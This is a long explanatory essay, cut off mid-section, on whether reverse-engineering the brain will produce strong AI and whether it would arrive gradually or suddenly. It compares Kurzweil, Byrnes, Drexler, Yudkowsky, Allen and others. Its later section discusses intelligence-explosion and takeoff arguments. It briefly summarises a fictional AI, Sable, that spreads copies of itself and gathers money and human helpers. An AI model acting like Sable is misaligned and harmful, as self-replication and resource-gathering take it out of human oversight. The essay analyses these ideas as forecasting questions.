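# Will reverse-engineering the brain produce strong AI, and would it arrive by accumulation or by a single breakthrough?

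## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Reverse-engineering the brain means working out its principles of operation from its structure and activity, in order to build machines that use them. It is one proposed route to strong AI, which is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human intelligence in all areas. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that researchers would learn how each region of the human brain works, add this knowledge to AI engineers' existing techniques, and reach strong AI around 2029.

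That forecast answers two questions. The first is whether the ideas for strong AI will come from the brain or from somewhere else. The second is whether strong AI will arrive by accumulation, as people combine many separate advances over time, or by a single breakthrough, one discovery that supplies most of what was missing. Neither answer determines the other, and each of the four combinations has supporters. For example, someone can expect the ideas to come from neuroscience and still expect strong AI to arrive suddenly rather than through slow region-by-region work.

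The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, looks to the brain as Kurzweil does, but expects one decisive discovery, of a fairly simple learning algorithm that he thinks the human brain already runs. The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pictures research and development producing AI systems "quite unlike minds" that automate human tasks bit by bit. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, also doesn't use the brain as a blueprint, but he expects machine ability to rise sharply once AI can improve itself.

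| | Accumulation | Single breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| **Ideas from the brain** | Kurzweil | Byrnes |
| **Ideas from elsewhere** | Drexler | Yudkowsky |

Some of these views fit the table only loosely. Kurzweil's set of techniques includes many that don't come from the brain. Byrnes thinks the missing algorithm is the brain's, but he expects it to come from AI researchers working on small experimental models rather than from a neuroscience laboratory. Yudkowsky is the hardest to place, because his main argument is about feedback, in which better AI makes better AI, rather than about a discovery. He belongs in the right-hand column mostly because he thought in 2008 that computing power had far outpaced anyone's understanding of how to make computers think, so that getting the theory right could produce "a huge, discontinuous jolt". The bottom row can also include people who favor scaling,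 which means improving AI by training general methods with more computation and data, and they can go in either column.

### What counts as strong AI

Kurzweil uses "strong AI" in two ways. He defines it as artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence, but he also writes that "the era of strong AI" will have started once there are Turing-level machines, which can pass the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The last tasks he expects machines to master before that point are reviewing a movie, holding a press conference and translating speech, since all of them require a human grasp of language.

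He can switch between the two meanings because he thinks a machine that matches people will soon surpass them. Once one machine has learned a skill, others can load it. Machines can also pool their memory and computing power, and one machine can perform many skills at the highest level, while a person has time to master only a few. Even so, he expects a machine to pass the Turing test around 2029, but doesn't expect the enormous expansion of intelligence he calls the Singularity until the mid-2040s.

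The lower threshold is blurry. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor twenty thousand dollars that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the two men needed months to agree on the rules, including what should count as a "machine" and a "human". Kurzweil expects early claims of success to be wrong, and general agreement to come only some time after a machine has really passed. He also discusses a harder test from the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, in which a machine has to pass for an elite scientist in several chosen fields, judged by another leading scientist in each. Kurzweil expects machines to manage this in some fields at about the time they pass the Turing test, and in all fields later.

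Other writers use different criteria. Byrnes writes of artificial general intelligence (AGI), now the more common name for roughly the same thing, and his criterion is whether an AI can carry out a large project without human intervention, such as writing a business plan, founding the company and growing it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue. Drexler doubts that we should be looking for a single machine. Four years after his report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he again treated general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. So two people can agree about what present machines do and still disagree about whether strong AI has arrived, or how near it is.

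Narrow AI is easier to define. It is AI that does one useful task that once required human intelligence. Kurzweil's examples include MYCIN, a 1970s program that could only diagnose infections and recommend treatments, which it did by applying if-then rules. In a 1979 comparison, expert evaluators judged that it did at least as well as any of the physicians.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to mean the thesis that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things. The dispute over reverse-engineering the brain is instead about what machines can do.

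### Neurons and networks

A neuron is a cell that gathers input from other neurons and, when that input is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse down a long fiber. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next, usually by releasing a chemical, and experience can make it stronger or weaker. Kurzweil estimates that a human brain has a hundred trillion connections between neurons. Yudkowsky says a neuron sends about 100 pulses per second at best, compared with two billion cycles per second for a 2008 computer processor.

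The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles much of perception, language and planning. Byrnes describes it as about 100 million repeats of one small unit, each with six or so layers of neurons. He points out that the dozens of theories about what the layers do contradict one another.

An artificial neural network is software made of many simple, connected units loosely modeled on neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, which correspond to synapse strengths, then adds up the results and passes on one number. With inputs *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃* and weights *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃*, the output is *f*(*w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + *w₃x₃*), where *f* is a fixed function, such as one that turns any negative total into zero.

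Training means automatically adjusting those weights until the network does its task better. Typically a program compares the network's output with the right answer, adjusts every weight in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this very many times. Other kinds of software can learn from data too. Kurzweil's speech recognizers used Markov models, a statistical method for modeling sequences. His team gave the software thousands of hours of transcribed speech, and it learned the patterns from those without being told that English has about forty-four basic speech sounds.

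Reinforcement learning is training by reward. The program acts, receives a score, and shifts toward the actions that scored higher, without being given the right answers. A chess program can learn this way from only the rules and a record of which games it won.

### How much of the brain to borrow

"From the brain" can mean three quite different things, and they ask for very different amounts of knowledge.

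The deepest level is whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software closely enough to reproduce its behavior. In principle, this doesn't require understanding how the brain works, just as a scribe can copy a page in a language he cannot read. It does require an immense amount of data, starting with a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Efforts to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, are attempts at whole brain emulation on the smallest scale.

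A researcher can also extract a mechanism by working out one thing the brain does and rebuilding it in software, without reproducing the biology. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, a network for recognizing written characters. Physiologists had found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge in one exact place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area. Fukushima alternated layers of units that behaved in these two ways, so that his network could still recognize a shape that had moved a little.

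Loose inspiration takes even less from the brain. The standard example is the basic artificial neural network, whose designers kept the idea of many simple units with adjustable connections and dropped nearly everything else about real neurons.

Kurzweil similarly distinguishes future AI tools that will come directly from brain reverse engineering, tools "merely inspired by what we know about the brain," and tools with no basis in it. MYCIN is a clear example of the last kind, since rules of its kind came from interviews with human experts. Kurzweil's plan calls for detailed simulations of every brain region in order to learn the brain's principles of operation and apply them on other hardware, so it is extraction on a large scale.

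This affects what counts as evidence. The success of neural networks shows that borrowing loosely from the brain can work very well. It is weak support for the claim that engineers need detailed models of brain regions, because people built the networks without such models. If every attempt to emulate a worm failed, that would be strong evidence against copying a human brain any time soon, but it would barely change the chances of extracting one more useful mechanism.

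### Three meanings of "sudden"

Whether strong AI would arrive suddenly is also ambiguous, because people use "sudden" to describe different kinds of progress. They may mean an insight, in which researchers come to understand something important that they had missed. They may mean a jump in measured ability, where one system scores far higher on some test than the system before it. Or they may mean a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it within days, weeks or months.

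An insight can come without a jump or a takeoff. Thomas Bayes's rule for weighing evidence was published in 1763, but according to Kurzweil, it did not give engineers a solid way to combine thousands or millions of uncertain rules in one program until the decade or so before his book. One result was a good spam filter.

An AI system's performance can jump without a new insight. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 70 percent of the time will finish the task about 3 percent of the time (0.7 multiplied by itself ten times). If more training raises its accuracy to 90 percent per step, it will finish about 35 percent of the time. Measured only by finished tasks, performance has risen more than tenfold, although nobody has discovered anything. The system may still be far below human level at everything else.

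A takeoff could happen without either of the others. For example, an AI might reach human level through forty years of small improvements. Its builders might then run a million copies of it as AI researchers, and the copies might make ten thousand more small improvements in a month. By the end of that month, the AI would be far more capable than any human, even though no version was dramatically better than the one before and no single idea was responsible.

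The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a simple equation that helps to keep these apart. As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, presents it:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

The rate at which a system improves is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard it is to improve with a given effort. A great insight lowers recalcitrance, while the million copies increase optimization power. If the effort grows a thousandfold and the difficulty stays the same, progress is a thousand times faster without any new idea. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries, so a hard takeoff of several months would count as moderate on his scale.

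The three can also coincide. Bostrom considers a case in which programmers lack one key insight for a long time while everything else falls into place. When the insight comes, the AI might "leapfrog from below to radically above human level". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that human intelligence is too complex and many-sided for one insight to be enough, and that AI research had advanced slowly but steadily for sixty years. This objection to a single insight doesn't apply to the takeoff in the previous example, because the million copies didn't need one.

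The views in the table don't divide neatly into "gradual" and "sudden" when sorted this way. Kurzweil expects insights to come gradually, and he writes that the era of strong AI "will creep up on us". But he also expects performance at each skill to go "quickly from pathetic to daunting", which is a jump in measured ability. He then expects well over a decade to pass between human-level machines and the vast expansion he foresees. Yudkowsky is committed mainly to the takeoff. Byrnes expects an insight, a jump and a takeoff in quick succession, and he thinks the takeoff would probably be extremely sharp even if the AI never improved itself.

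## Kurzweil's view: models of brain regions join a growing set of tools

Kurzweil's forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* is a chain of six claims:

1. Brain scanners and computers improve exponentially, so researchers will soon be able to watch the brain's circuits at work.
2. Researchers can model the brain one region at a time.
3. Each good model gives engineers a technique that they can run on a computer.
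4. Engineers can combine these techniques with one another and with the ones they already have.
5. As they do so, narrow AI takes on wider tasks and becomes "less narrow."
6. Eventually people do nothing better than machines, and strong AI has arrived without any single dramatic day.

The first two claims are about neuroscience and the last three are about engineering. The third connects them, and it had the least evidence in 2005.

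### Scanning and modeling the brain

In the chapter *Achieving the Software of Human Intelligence*, Kurzweil compares the brain science of his day to studying a computer by placing magnetic sensors around its case. You might notice that one circuit board gets busy whenever the machine updates a database, but you would learn little about how the update works. An engineer who wants to copy a competitor's product attaches probes to specific points in the circuit and follows the signals. Kurzweil expected neuroscientists to have similarly precise tools soon.

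In 2005, neither functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) nor magnetoencephalography (MEG) could show a single neuron. fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, could distinguish spots one to three millimeters wide but needed a second or more to do it. MEG, which picks up the brain's weak magnetic fields from outside the skull, could follow events a millisecond apart but blurred everything within about a centimeter. However, Kurzweil estimated that the resolution of noninvasive scanners, measured by volume, was doubling about every twelve months. At that rate, it would take about twenty years to shrink the smallest visible cube from one millimeter on a side to a hundredth of a millimeter, roughly the width of a neuron's cell body, because a millionfold reduction in volume takes twenty doublings.

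Besides relying on that curve, he expected that in the 2020s billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record neurons from close up. No such robots exist as of late 2026.

Kurzweil estimated that reproducing what the brain's regions do would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, while simulating every detail of every synapse would take 10¹⁹. The thousandfold gap reflects the second claim in the chain, that a region is easier to describe than the cells inside it. He compares this to electronics, where the equations for one real transistor are complicated, but a few formulas can describe a circuit of several hundred transistors that multiplies two numbers.

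Kurzweil relies mainly on two working models of brain regions. One is software by the neuroscientist Lloyd Watts that reproduces a large part of the human hearing system in real time. It carries out the transformation that each region performs, such as comparing when a sound reaches the left and right ears in order to locate it, without simulating individual neurons. Watts then used the model as the first stage of a speech recognizer, where it could pick out one speaker from background noise. According to Kurzweil, who advised Watts's company, automated speech recognition had not done that before.

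Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and their colleagues at the University of Texas built a bottom-up simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that coordinates movement. The simulation had more than ten thousand neurons and three hundred thousand synapses, and a program wired the neurons together at random within certain rules. The team then tried a classic learning experiment, in which a person hears a tone just as a puff of air hits the eyelid, and after one or two hundred repetitions blinks at the tone alone. After the team tuned a number of parameters, the simulation learned and unlearned the blink roughly as people and animals do. When they deleted parts of the network, the results resembled those from rabbits with damage to the cerebellum.

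This is good evidence that researchers can model some regions, but the cerebellum simulation was tiny. One Purkinje cell, the type of neuron that supplies most of the cerebellum's output, receives about 200,000 synapses, so the whole simulation had fewer synapses than two of these cells.

These were also some of the easiest regions to model. Watts deliberately began at the ear, the best-understood part of the auditory system, and the cerebellum's wiring is unusually uniform. Kurzweil counted a couple of dozen modeled regions out of several hundred. For vision he reported preliminary models of two areas, with thirty-six left to model, and he called the cerebral cortex the least understood part of the brain. He projected detailed models of every region by the late 2020s, which still look distant. He was therefore extrapolating from hearing and movement to the regions that do most of the thinking.

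### A toolkit with three sources

Most of Kurzweil's examples are easy to sort into tools derived from the brain, tools inspired by it and tools unrelated to it, though he doesn't sort them this way himself.

| Source of the tool | Examples | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Derived from the brain | Watts's hearing model | Separates and locates sounds by the same steps as the ear and brain stem |
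| Inspired by the brain | Artificial neural networks | Learn to recognize patterns by adjusting the connections between simple units |
| Unrelated to the brain | Expert systems | Apply if-then rules that engineers collect from human specialists |
| Unrelated to the brain | Game-tree search | Lists each possible move, each reply to it, and so on, then picks the best line |
| Unrelated to the brain | Genetic algorithms | Breed better designs by simulated evolution |

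Genetic algorithms are modeled on evolution rather than the brain. To design a jet engine, the program generates thousands of random designs and tests each one in a simulator. It keeps the best, combines pairs of them, makes a few random changes, and repeats until the designs stop improving. Kurzweil reports that researchers at General Electric used this method on an engine with more than a hundred variables, and that the resulting designs met the constraints more precisely than those produced by conventional methods.

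The first row of the table has only one entry. Kurzweil acknowledges that engineers had only recently obtained models of brain regions detailed enough to influence AI design, and that they had developed the older methods without such models. Even some of his examples of brain-derived methods are doubtful. He describes the roboticist Hans Moravec as reverse-engineering the retina and the early stages of vision, but adds in an endnote that Moravec worked out the mathematics independently of biological models and that the similarities were noticed only afterward.

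His forecast of strong AI is more secure than his forecast about neuroscience because it draws on three sources of tools. If brain research stalled, the other two could still produce tools, and strong AI might arrive on schedule. Its arrival would then be weak evidence on whether he was right to look to the brain. Kurzweil himself considers the brain the most important source. In an earlier essay, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he wrote that engineers have "a specific game plan" for human-level AI because they can learn how to program it from the brain.

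### How a speech recognizer combines several methods

Kurzweil thinks the most powerful way to build AI is to combine approaches. He points out that none of the brain's regions reaches human-level performance alone, although the whole brain does. His main example is the speech recognition software his company developed.

The company built several recognizers that worked in different ways. Some applied human experts' rules about sounds and language. Others parsed sentences, identifying the subject, the verb and so on. Still others were Markov models trained on recordings. The engineers then added a program they called an "expert manager," which learned the strengths and weaknesses of each recognizer and combined their answers.

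Kurzweil doesn't give the formula, but a weighted average is the simplest way to do it. Suppose someone says "it was a gray day," which sounds almost the same as "it was a grade A." Each recognizer assigns a probability to both readings, and the manager multiplies these by weights that it has learned from earlier recordings. With invented numbers:

| Recognizer | Weight | "a gray day" | "a grade A" |
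|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Sound rules | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sentence parser | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.575** | **0.425** |

The manager selects "a gray day," even though two of the three recognizers ranked "a grade A" first. The parser's confidence was far higher than theirs, because "a grade A" leaves an adjective with no noun to describe.

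In this way, a technique that is unreliable by itself can still raise the accuracy of the whole system, but only if the recognizers make different mistakes. If three recognizers are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 90 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they all misrecognize the same words, the vote will be right 80 percent of the time, the same as one recognizer alone.

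The example supports strong AI less well than it supports speech recognition, which later moved away from such committees. All the recognizers did the same job, and the manager could be trained using transcripts that showed which of them had been right. Joining a chess program to a medical program produces a machine with two skills, but it is much less clear how the machine would use one skill to help with the other, or how the manager would be trained when nobody knows the right answer. Kurzweil does mention more ambitious combinations. For example, a genetic algorithm could choose the layout of a neural network, and the network's output could then steer a search program. He also cites Novamente, the computer scientist Ben Goertzel's design for combining many methods into a general-purpose AI.

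### Why Kurzweil doesn't expect a single breakthrough

As engineers combine more methods, Kurzweil expects each AI system to cover a broader field and to have several ways to attack a problem in case one fails. He illustrated this in a cartoon for a 1999 book, in which a worried man writes signs listing what only people can do. Signs such as "play master chess" and "recognize faces" already lie on the floor, while "drive cars," "clean a house" and "have common sense" are still on the wall. In 2005 he expected more signs to fall within a few years. He expected the language signs to fall last, because he believed no simple trick would let a machine hold a convincing conversation.

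Kurzweil thinks people underestimate this kind of progress because they stop calling a technique AI once it works. The field then always seems to have achieved nothing, because only the unsolved problems still count as AI. Character recognition, machine vision and data mining all became separate fields this way.

In *The Singularity*, a statement for the website Edge, Kurzweil calls the brain very complex and says "we're not going to achieve a total understanding through one simple breakthrough." He then lists what he sees as signs of progress, including better scanners, better models of neurons and several dozen models of brain regions.

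Kurzweil allows for large individual advances. In 1965 the fast Fourier transform, a new algorithm for splitting a signal into its frequencies, cut the number of operations for a typical case by a factor of about two hundred. He also cites a class of equations for which programmers reduced the number of operations three-hundred-thousand-fold between 1945 and 1985. That averages to a gain of 38 percent a year, although the actual gains needn't have come so evenly. Accumulation in his sense is therefore compatible with many small breakthroughs, but he doesn't think any one of them would supply most of what is missing.

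### The dates, and a hundred people from a shopping mall

The 2005 timetable runs as follows:

- **By about 2018:** computers with the power of a human brain are available at a reasonable cost.
- **Late 2020s:** researchers have detailed models of every brain region.
- **Around 2029:** a machine passes the Turing test.
- **2030s:** a period of "consolidation," in which machines add skills and absorb human knowledge.
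- **Mid-2040s:** the Singularity, when human intelligence, by then mostly nonbiological, has grown a billionfold.

Kurzweil bases the last date on a calculation about hardware. He puts the computing power of all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is ten billion people times 10¹⁶ each. He expects that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy that much computing power, and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times as much money, so one year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. He warns elsewhere in the book that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, so a billion times the computation would not necessarily mean a billion times the intelligence.

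Many writers think that human-level AI would almost immediately begin runaway self-improvement, with each round taking less time than the last. Kurzweil accepts this logic and calls his own view "only slightly different," but he disagrees about when the process would start.

Kurzweil imagines asking a hundred people from a shopping mall to improve human intelligence. Even with the blueprints for the brain, they wouldn't get very far, and they would probably struggle to build a simple computer. Letting them think faster and remember more wouldn't immediately solve the problem. A machine that has only just passed the Turing test is in roughly their position, because the test requires it to match an average educated person. A hundred scientists and engineers with the right training could improve a design they had access to. So the acceleration begins once machines can do the work of a hundred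 such people, then a thousand, then a million, all at much higher speed. Reaching that stage takes time, because machines must first master the technical skills and related knowledge.

The analogy holds only if machines become good conversationalists before they become good engineers, and some of Kurzweil's other claims suggest the opposite order. He observes that early AI programs proved theorems and diagnosed infections but came nowhere near a child's grasp of language. He says that a machine able to pass Feigenbaum's test for elite scientists could improve its own design, and he expects machines to pass that test in some fields at about the same time as the Turing test. If computer science is one of those fields, the first machine to pass the Turing test will be more like the engineers than the shoppers. He also thinks that a machine could complete a twenty-year education in a few weeks.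 So he has a decent argument for some delay, but not for one of fifteen years.

### Allen and Greaves's "complexity brake"

In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review* with "The Singularity Isn't Near." AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument. They argue that strong AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They think all three are unlikely to succeed by 2045.

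Their main reason is what they call the complexity brake. Understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more," they write in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). Each advance reveals more variation to explain, and explaining it requires more specialized knowledge. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, reproduces another part of the argument, in which Allen and Greaves contrast the brain with a computer full of identical transistors. They think evolution has shaped every brain structure for its own job. If so, learning how one structure works will help much less with understanding the next.

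They think duplicating a brain doesn't avoid the problem, because even with a perfect scan you would still need to know how the parts behave. They add that science advances irregularly. Nobody could have scheduled the discovery of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after heavy use. Still, they disagree with Kurzweil mostly about speed. They don't call strong AI impossible, but they expect the singularity to be "a very long time coming," a phrase that *Existential risk from AI* also quotes.

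Kurzweil answered within days in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011). He complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only an essay of his from 2001, and said he had written *The Singularity Is Near* to deal with objections like theirs. Among other replies in the book, he argues that a region is simpler to model than its neurons, so complexity falls as researchers move up a level. He also argues that engineers already manage greater complexity. The software for a major defense system runs to tens of millions of lines, and Kurzweil says that the most complex industrial programs are more complicated than any existing simulation of a brain region. He has also accused specialists of "myopia," saying that people who spend years on one detail of a problem tend to underestimate how fast the whole field moves.

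His best reply is that the brain is built from repeated modules, a point he had made a year earlier in an exchange with the biologist PZ Myers. The cerebellum consists of one module, with four types of neurons, repeated about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. This repetition is hard to reconcile with the idea that every structure is unique. But a repeated module can still be difficult to understand, as the competing theories about the cortex's layers show.

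The two sides are also measuring different things. Kurzweil's exponential curves show the scanner resolution, data and computing power that go into research, while Allen and Greaves are talking about how much understanding comes out. Bostrom's equation, in which the rate of progress equals effort divided by difficulty, shows how both could be right. If research power and the difficulty of the next discovery both double every year, progress continues at a steady pace. If difficulty doubles only every two years, progress still speeds up, but its rate doubles every two years instead of every year.

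Nobody in the debate quantifies the difficulty. AI Impacts concludes that Allen's case is too qualitative to show that progress will miss a particular date, and that settling the question would require comparable measures of achievement in brain science and in AI. Kurzweil's case has the same gap, because he can show exponential improvement in the tools but not in understanding.

### What the size of the genome shows

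Some critics say the brain is too complicated to engineer. The biologist Thomas Ray, for instance, compared it to billions of lines of computer code. Kurzweil answers that the instructions for building a brain have to fit inside the human genome, which isn't very big.

His main calculation goes like this:

- The genome has about 3 billion pairs of DNA letters. Each pair can take one of four forms, which is 2 bits of information, so the total is 6 billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes.
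- Much of this is repetition. One sequence, called ALU, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. Kurzweil cites work suggesting that compression can remove 90 percent without losing anything, which leaves about 80 million bytes.
- He gives a range of 30 to 100 million bytes, because a shorter program might do the same job as much of the DNA that doesn't code for proteins.
- The brain's share is "slightly more than half" in one chapter and "perhaps two thirds" in another. That makes somewhere between 15 and 67 million bytes.

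As a check, he also counts genes. About 26,000 genes with 3,000 useful letters each come to 78 million letters, or some 20 million bytes. He reduces this to below 12 million by allowing for redundancy in the genetic code and further compression. He then guesses that the DNA controlling when genes switch on holds about as much information, for a total of roughly 24 million bytes.

Kurzweil's figure was 23 million bytes in *One Half an Argument* and about 50 million in his 2010 reply to Myers, which Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes. The 90 percent compression looks too optimistic, since programs designed for DNA usually shrink a single human genome by closer to a fifth. His argument doesn't depend on it, though, because even 800 million bytes is a manageable amount of information. If half of the 50 million bytes are for the brain, the design would come to about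 a million lines of code at 25 bytes a line, a thousandth of even one billion lines.

In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers argues that the whole approach is mistaken because the size of the genome puts no limit on the complexity of what develops from it. The genome starts a process, and every later interaction between cells, and between the organism and its surroundings, adds information. He says you couldn't learn how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on an Intel processor by counting its transistors. He also points out that neurons of the same type differ from one another in ways that matter and that the genome doesn't specify.

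Kurzweil agrees with part of this. He estimates that an adult brain holds about a billion times more information than the genome, and he says the extra comes from random wiring that organizes itself through experience. He would have an AI acquire it the same way, by learning. That is a reasonable answer to the Intel example, since a newborn's brain doesn't come with the software either. The cerebellum simulation also supports his view, because its makers specified only rules for the wiring and left the rest to chance. Myers's point about individual neurons is much stronger against copying a particular person's brain than against extracting the brain's general principles.

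But the size of the genome limits only the length of the design, not the difficulty of discovering it. A modern encryption key can be just 32 bytes long, yet anyone trying to guess it faces 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Biologists have had a nearly complete copy of the human genome since 2003, but nobody can read the brain's principles of operation from it. According to Skepticblog, Kurzweil and Myers agree that you have to study the brain itself.

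The genome is short partly because it relies on cells and chemistry to carry it out, so an engineer without cells may need a longer description. Kurzweil replies that the molecular machinery adds little information. He may well be right about the number of bytes, but predicting what that machinery will do can still take an enormous amount of computation.

The genome argument is a good reply to Ray, and it makes a compact learning system seem plausible, but it doesn't support any particular date. It also doesn't favor accumulation, because a short design could just as easily be one powerful algorithm that somebody finds all at once. Myers also complains that Kurzweil has no measure of how much we know about the brain now or how much we need to know, and so has no basis for choosing twenty years over five or fifty.

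### What the later books changed

In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil moved away from the idea that the brain has hundreds of regions using hundreds of different methods. He proposed that the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, consists of about 300 million pattern recognizers of roughly a hundred neurons each, all running the same basic procedure. Low-level recognizers detect things like the strokes of a letter, and higher ones combine these into letters, words and eventually ideas. He thought the procedure resembled the layered Markov models from his speech work. This brought him closer to people who expect one discovery to matter most, since, if he was right, understanding one recognizer would mean understanding much of the neocortex. But he still saw value in combining methods, and admired IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*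 in 2011, for weighing the results of many separate techniques.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gives large neural networks the role he once gave to detailed models of brain regions. He still presents them as a way of recreating the flexible, many-layered processing of the neocortex, but he credits their success largely to cheaper computation and more data. He thought that language models still lacked contextual memory, common sense and social skill, and he expected further progress to fix all three. The book still includes the tiny robots, now mainly as a way to connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s.

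Kurzweil kept the dates of 2029 and 2045 because the trend he trusts most, the falling price of computation, had continued. If those dates had depended on scanning and modeling the brain region by region, the slow progress of that work should have pushed them back.

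## The view that strong AI will arrive suddenly

Kurzweil expects about fifteen years to pass between the first human-level machine and the Singularity. Other writers expect months, days or even hours, and some think human-level AI will itself appear with little warning.

### From Turing's atomic pile to "AI go FOOM"

One early version of this view comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), who was answering the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He compared a machine to an atomic pile, a stack of uranium in which a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. In a small pile, the disturbance from one incoming neutron soon dies away. Above a critical size, the disturbance keeps growing until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical," because a new idea leads them to less than one further idea on average,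 but that a few were "supercritical" and could turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

Behavior near the threshold matters for the later debate. If each idea leads to 0.9 new ones on average, a single idea eventually produces ten, counting itself. At 0.99 the total is a hundred, and at 1 it no longer has a limit. Turing said he didn't think this comparison proved anything. He was also writing about ideas that lead to more ideas inside one mind, rather than machines that build better machines.

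The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, took that further step. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and the "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good didn't expect a long pause at the human level. He thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

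Good also believed that designing the first such machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. So he agreed with Kurzweil about where the ideas would come from, and with Yudkowsky about what would happen once the machine was built.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described a more abrupt change. He expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined one of them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters." The human era might be over a month or two later, or even a day or two later. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. If it was not going to happen, he expected computer hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate its increasingly complex design. Hardware kept improving,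 but the change he predicted hasn't happened either.

Yudkowsky turned these ideas into a detailed argument and called the result "FOOM." *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a definition of it as a "fast, local increase in capability," over weeks or hours, that leaves one AI much smarter than anything else around. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) returns to the atomic pile with figures from the first one, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached the same figure on their own, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew how to keep the pile below that point because he understood uranium far better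 than anyone understands intelligence.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book depends less on speed than Yudkowsky's earlier work, since its main argument is that nobody knows how to give a superhuman AI the goals its makers intend. In its fictional disaster, an AI called Sable spreads copies of itself and gathers money and human helpers before it becomes vastly more intelligent.

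These writers expect a sudden arrival for three main reasons: a missing insight, spare computing power and self-improvement. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky stressed that a hard takeoff could follow from any one of his arguments, even if the others failed. If the three arguments were independent and each had a 30 percent chance of being right, there would be about a 66 percent chance that at least one was right (1 − 0.7³). But they aren't independent, since all of them assume, for example, that there is a lot of room for improvement above the human level.

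### One missing insight

The first argument is about a discovery:

1. AI lacks one essential idea, or very few.
2. Until researchers find it, improving everything else adds little general intelligence.
3. By the time they find it, everything else is largely in place.
4. Therefore, the discovery will take AI from well below human level to human level or beyond in a single step.

Byrnes holds a brain-based version of this view, in which the missing idea is the learning algorithm of the cortex. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky cites the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence. The two species share about 95 percent of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, but only humans developed advanced technology. He thinks this "lightly suggests" that general intelligence is like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear.

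He saw the weakness in this himself. Evolution couldn't have built a brain that lacked only one part, because every ancestor had to survive with the brain it had. The lines also separated millions of years ago, leaving time for many changes. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that one improvement had led to the next. For example, our ancestors may have become better at modeling themselves by getting better at modeling others. That would explain the gap without a single decisive improvement.

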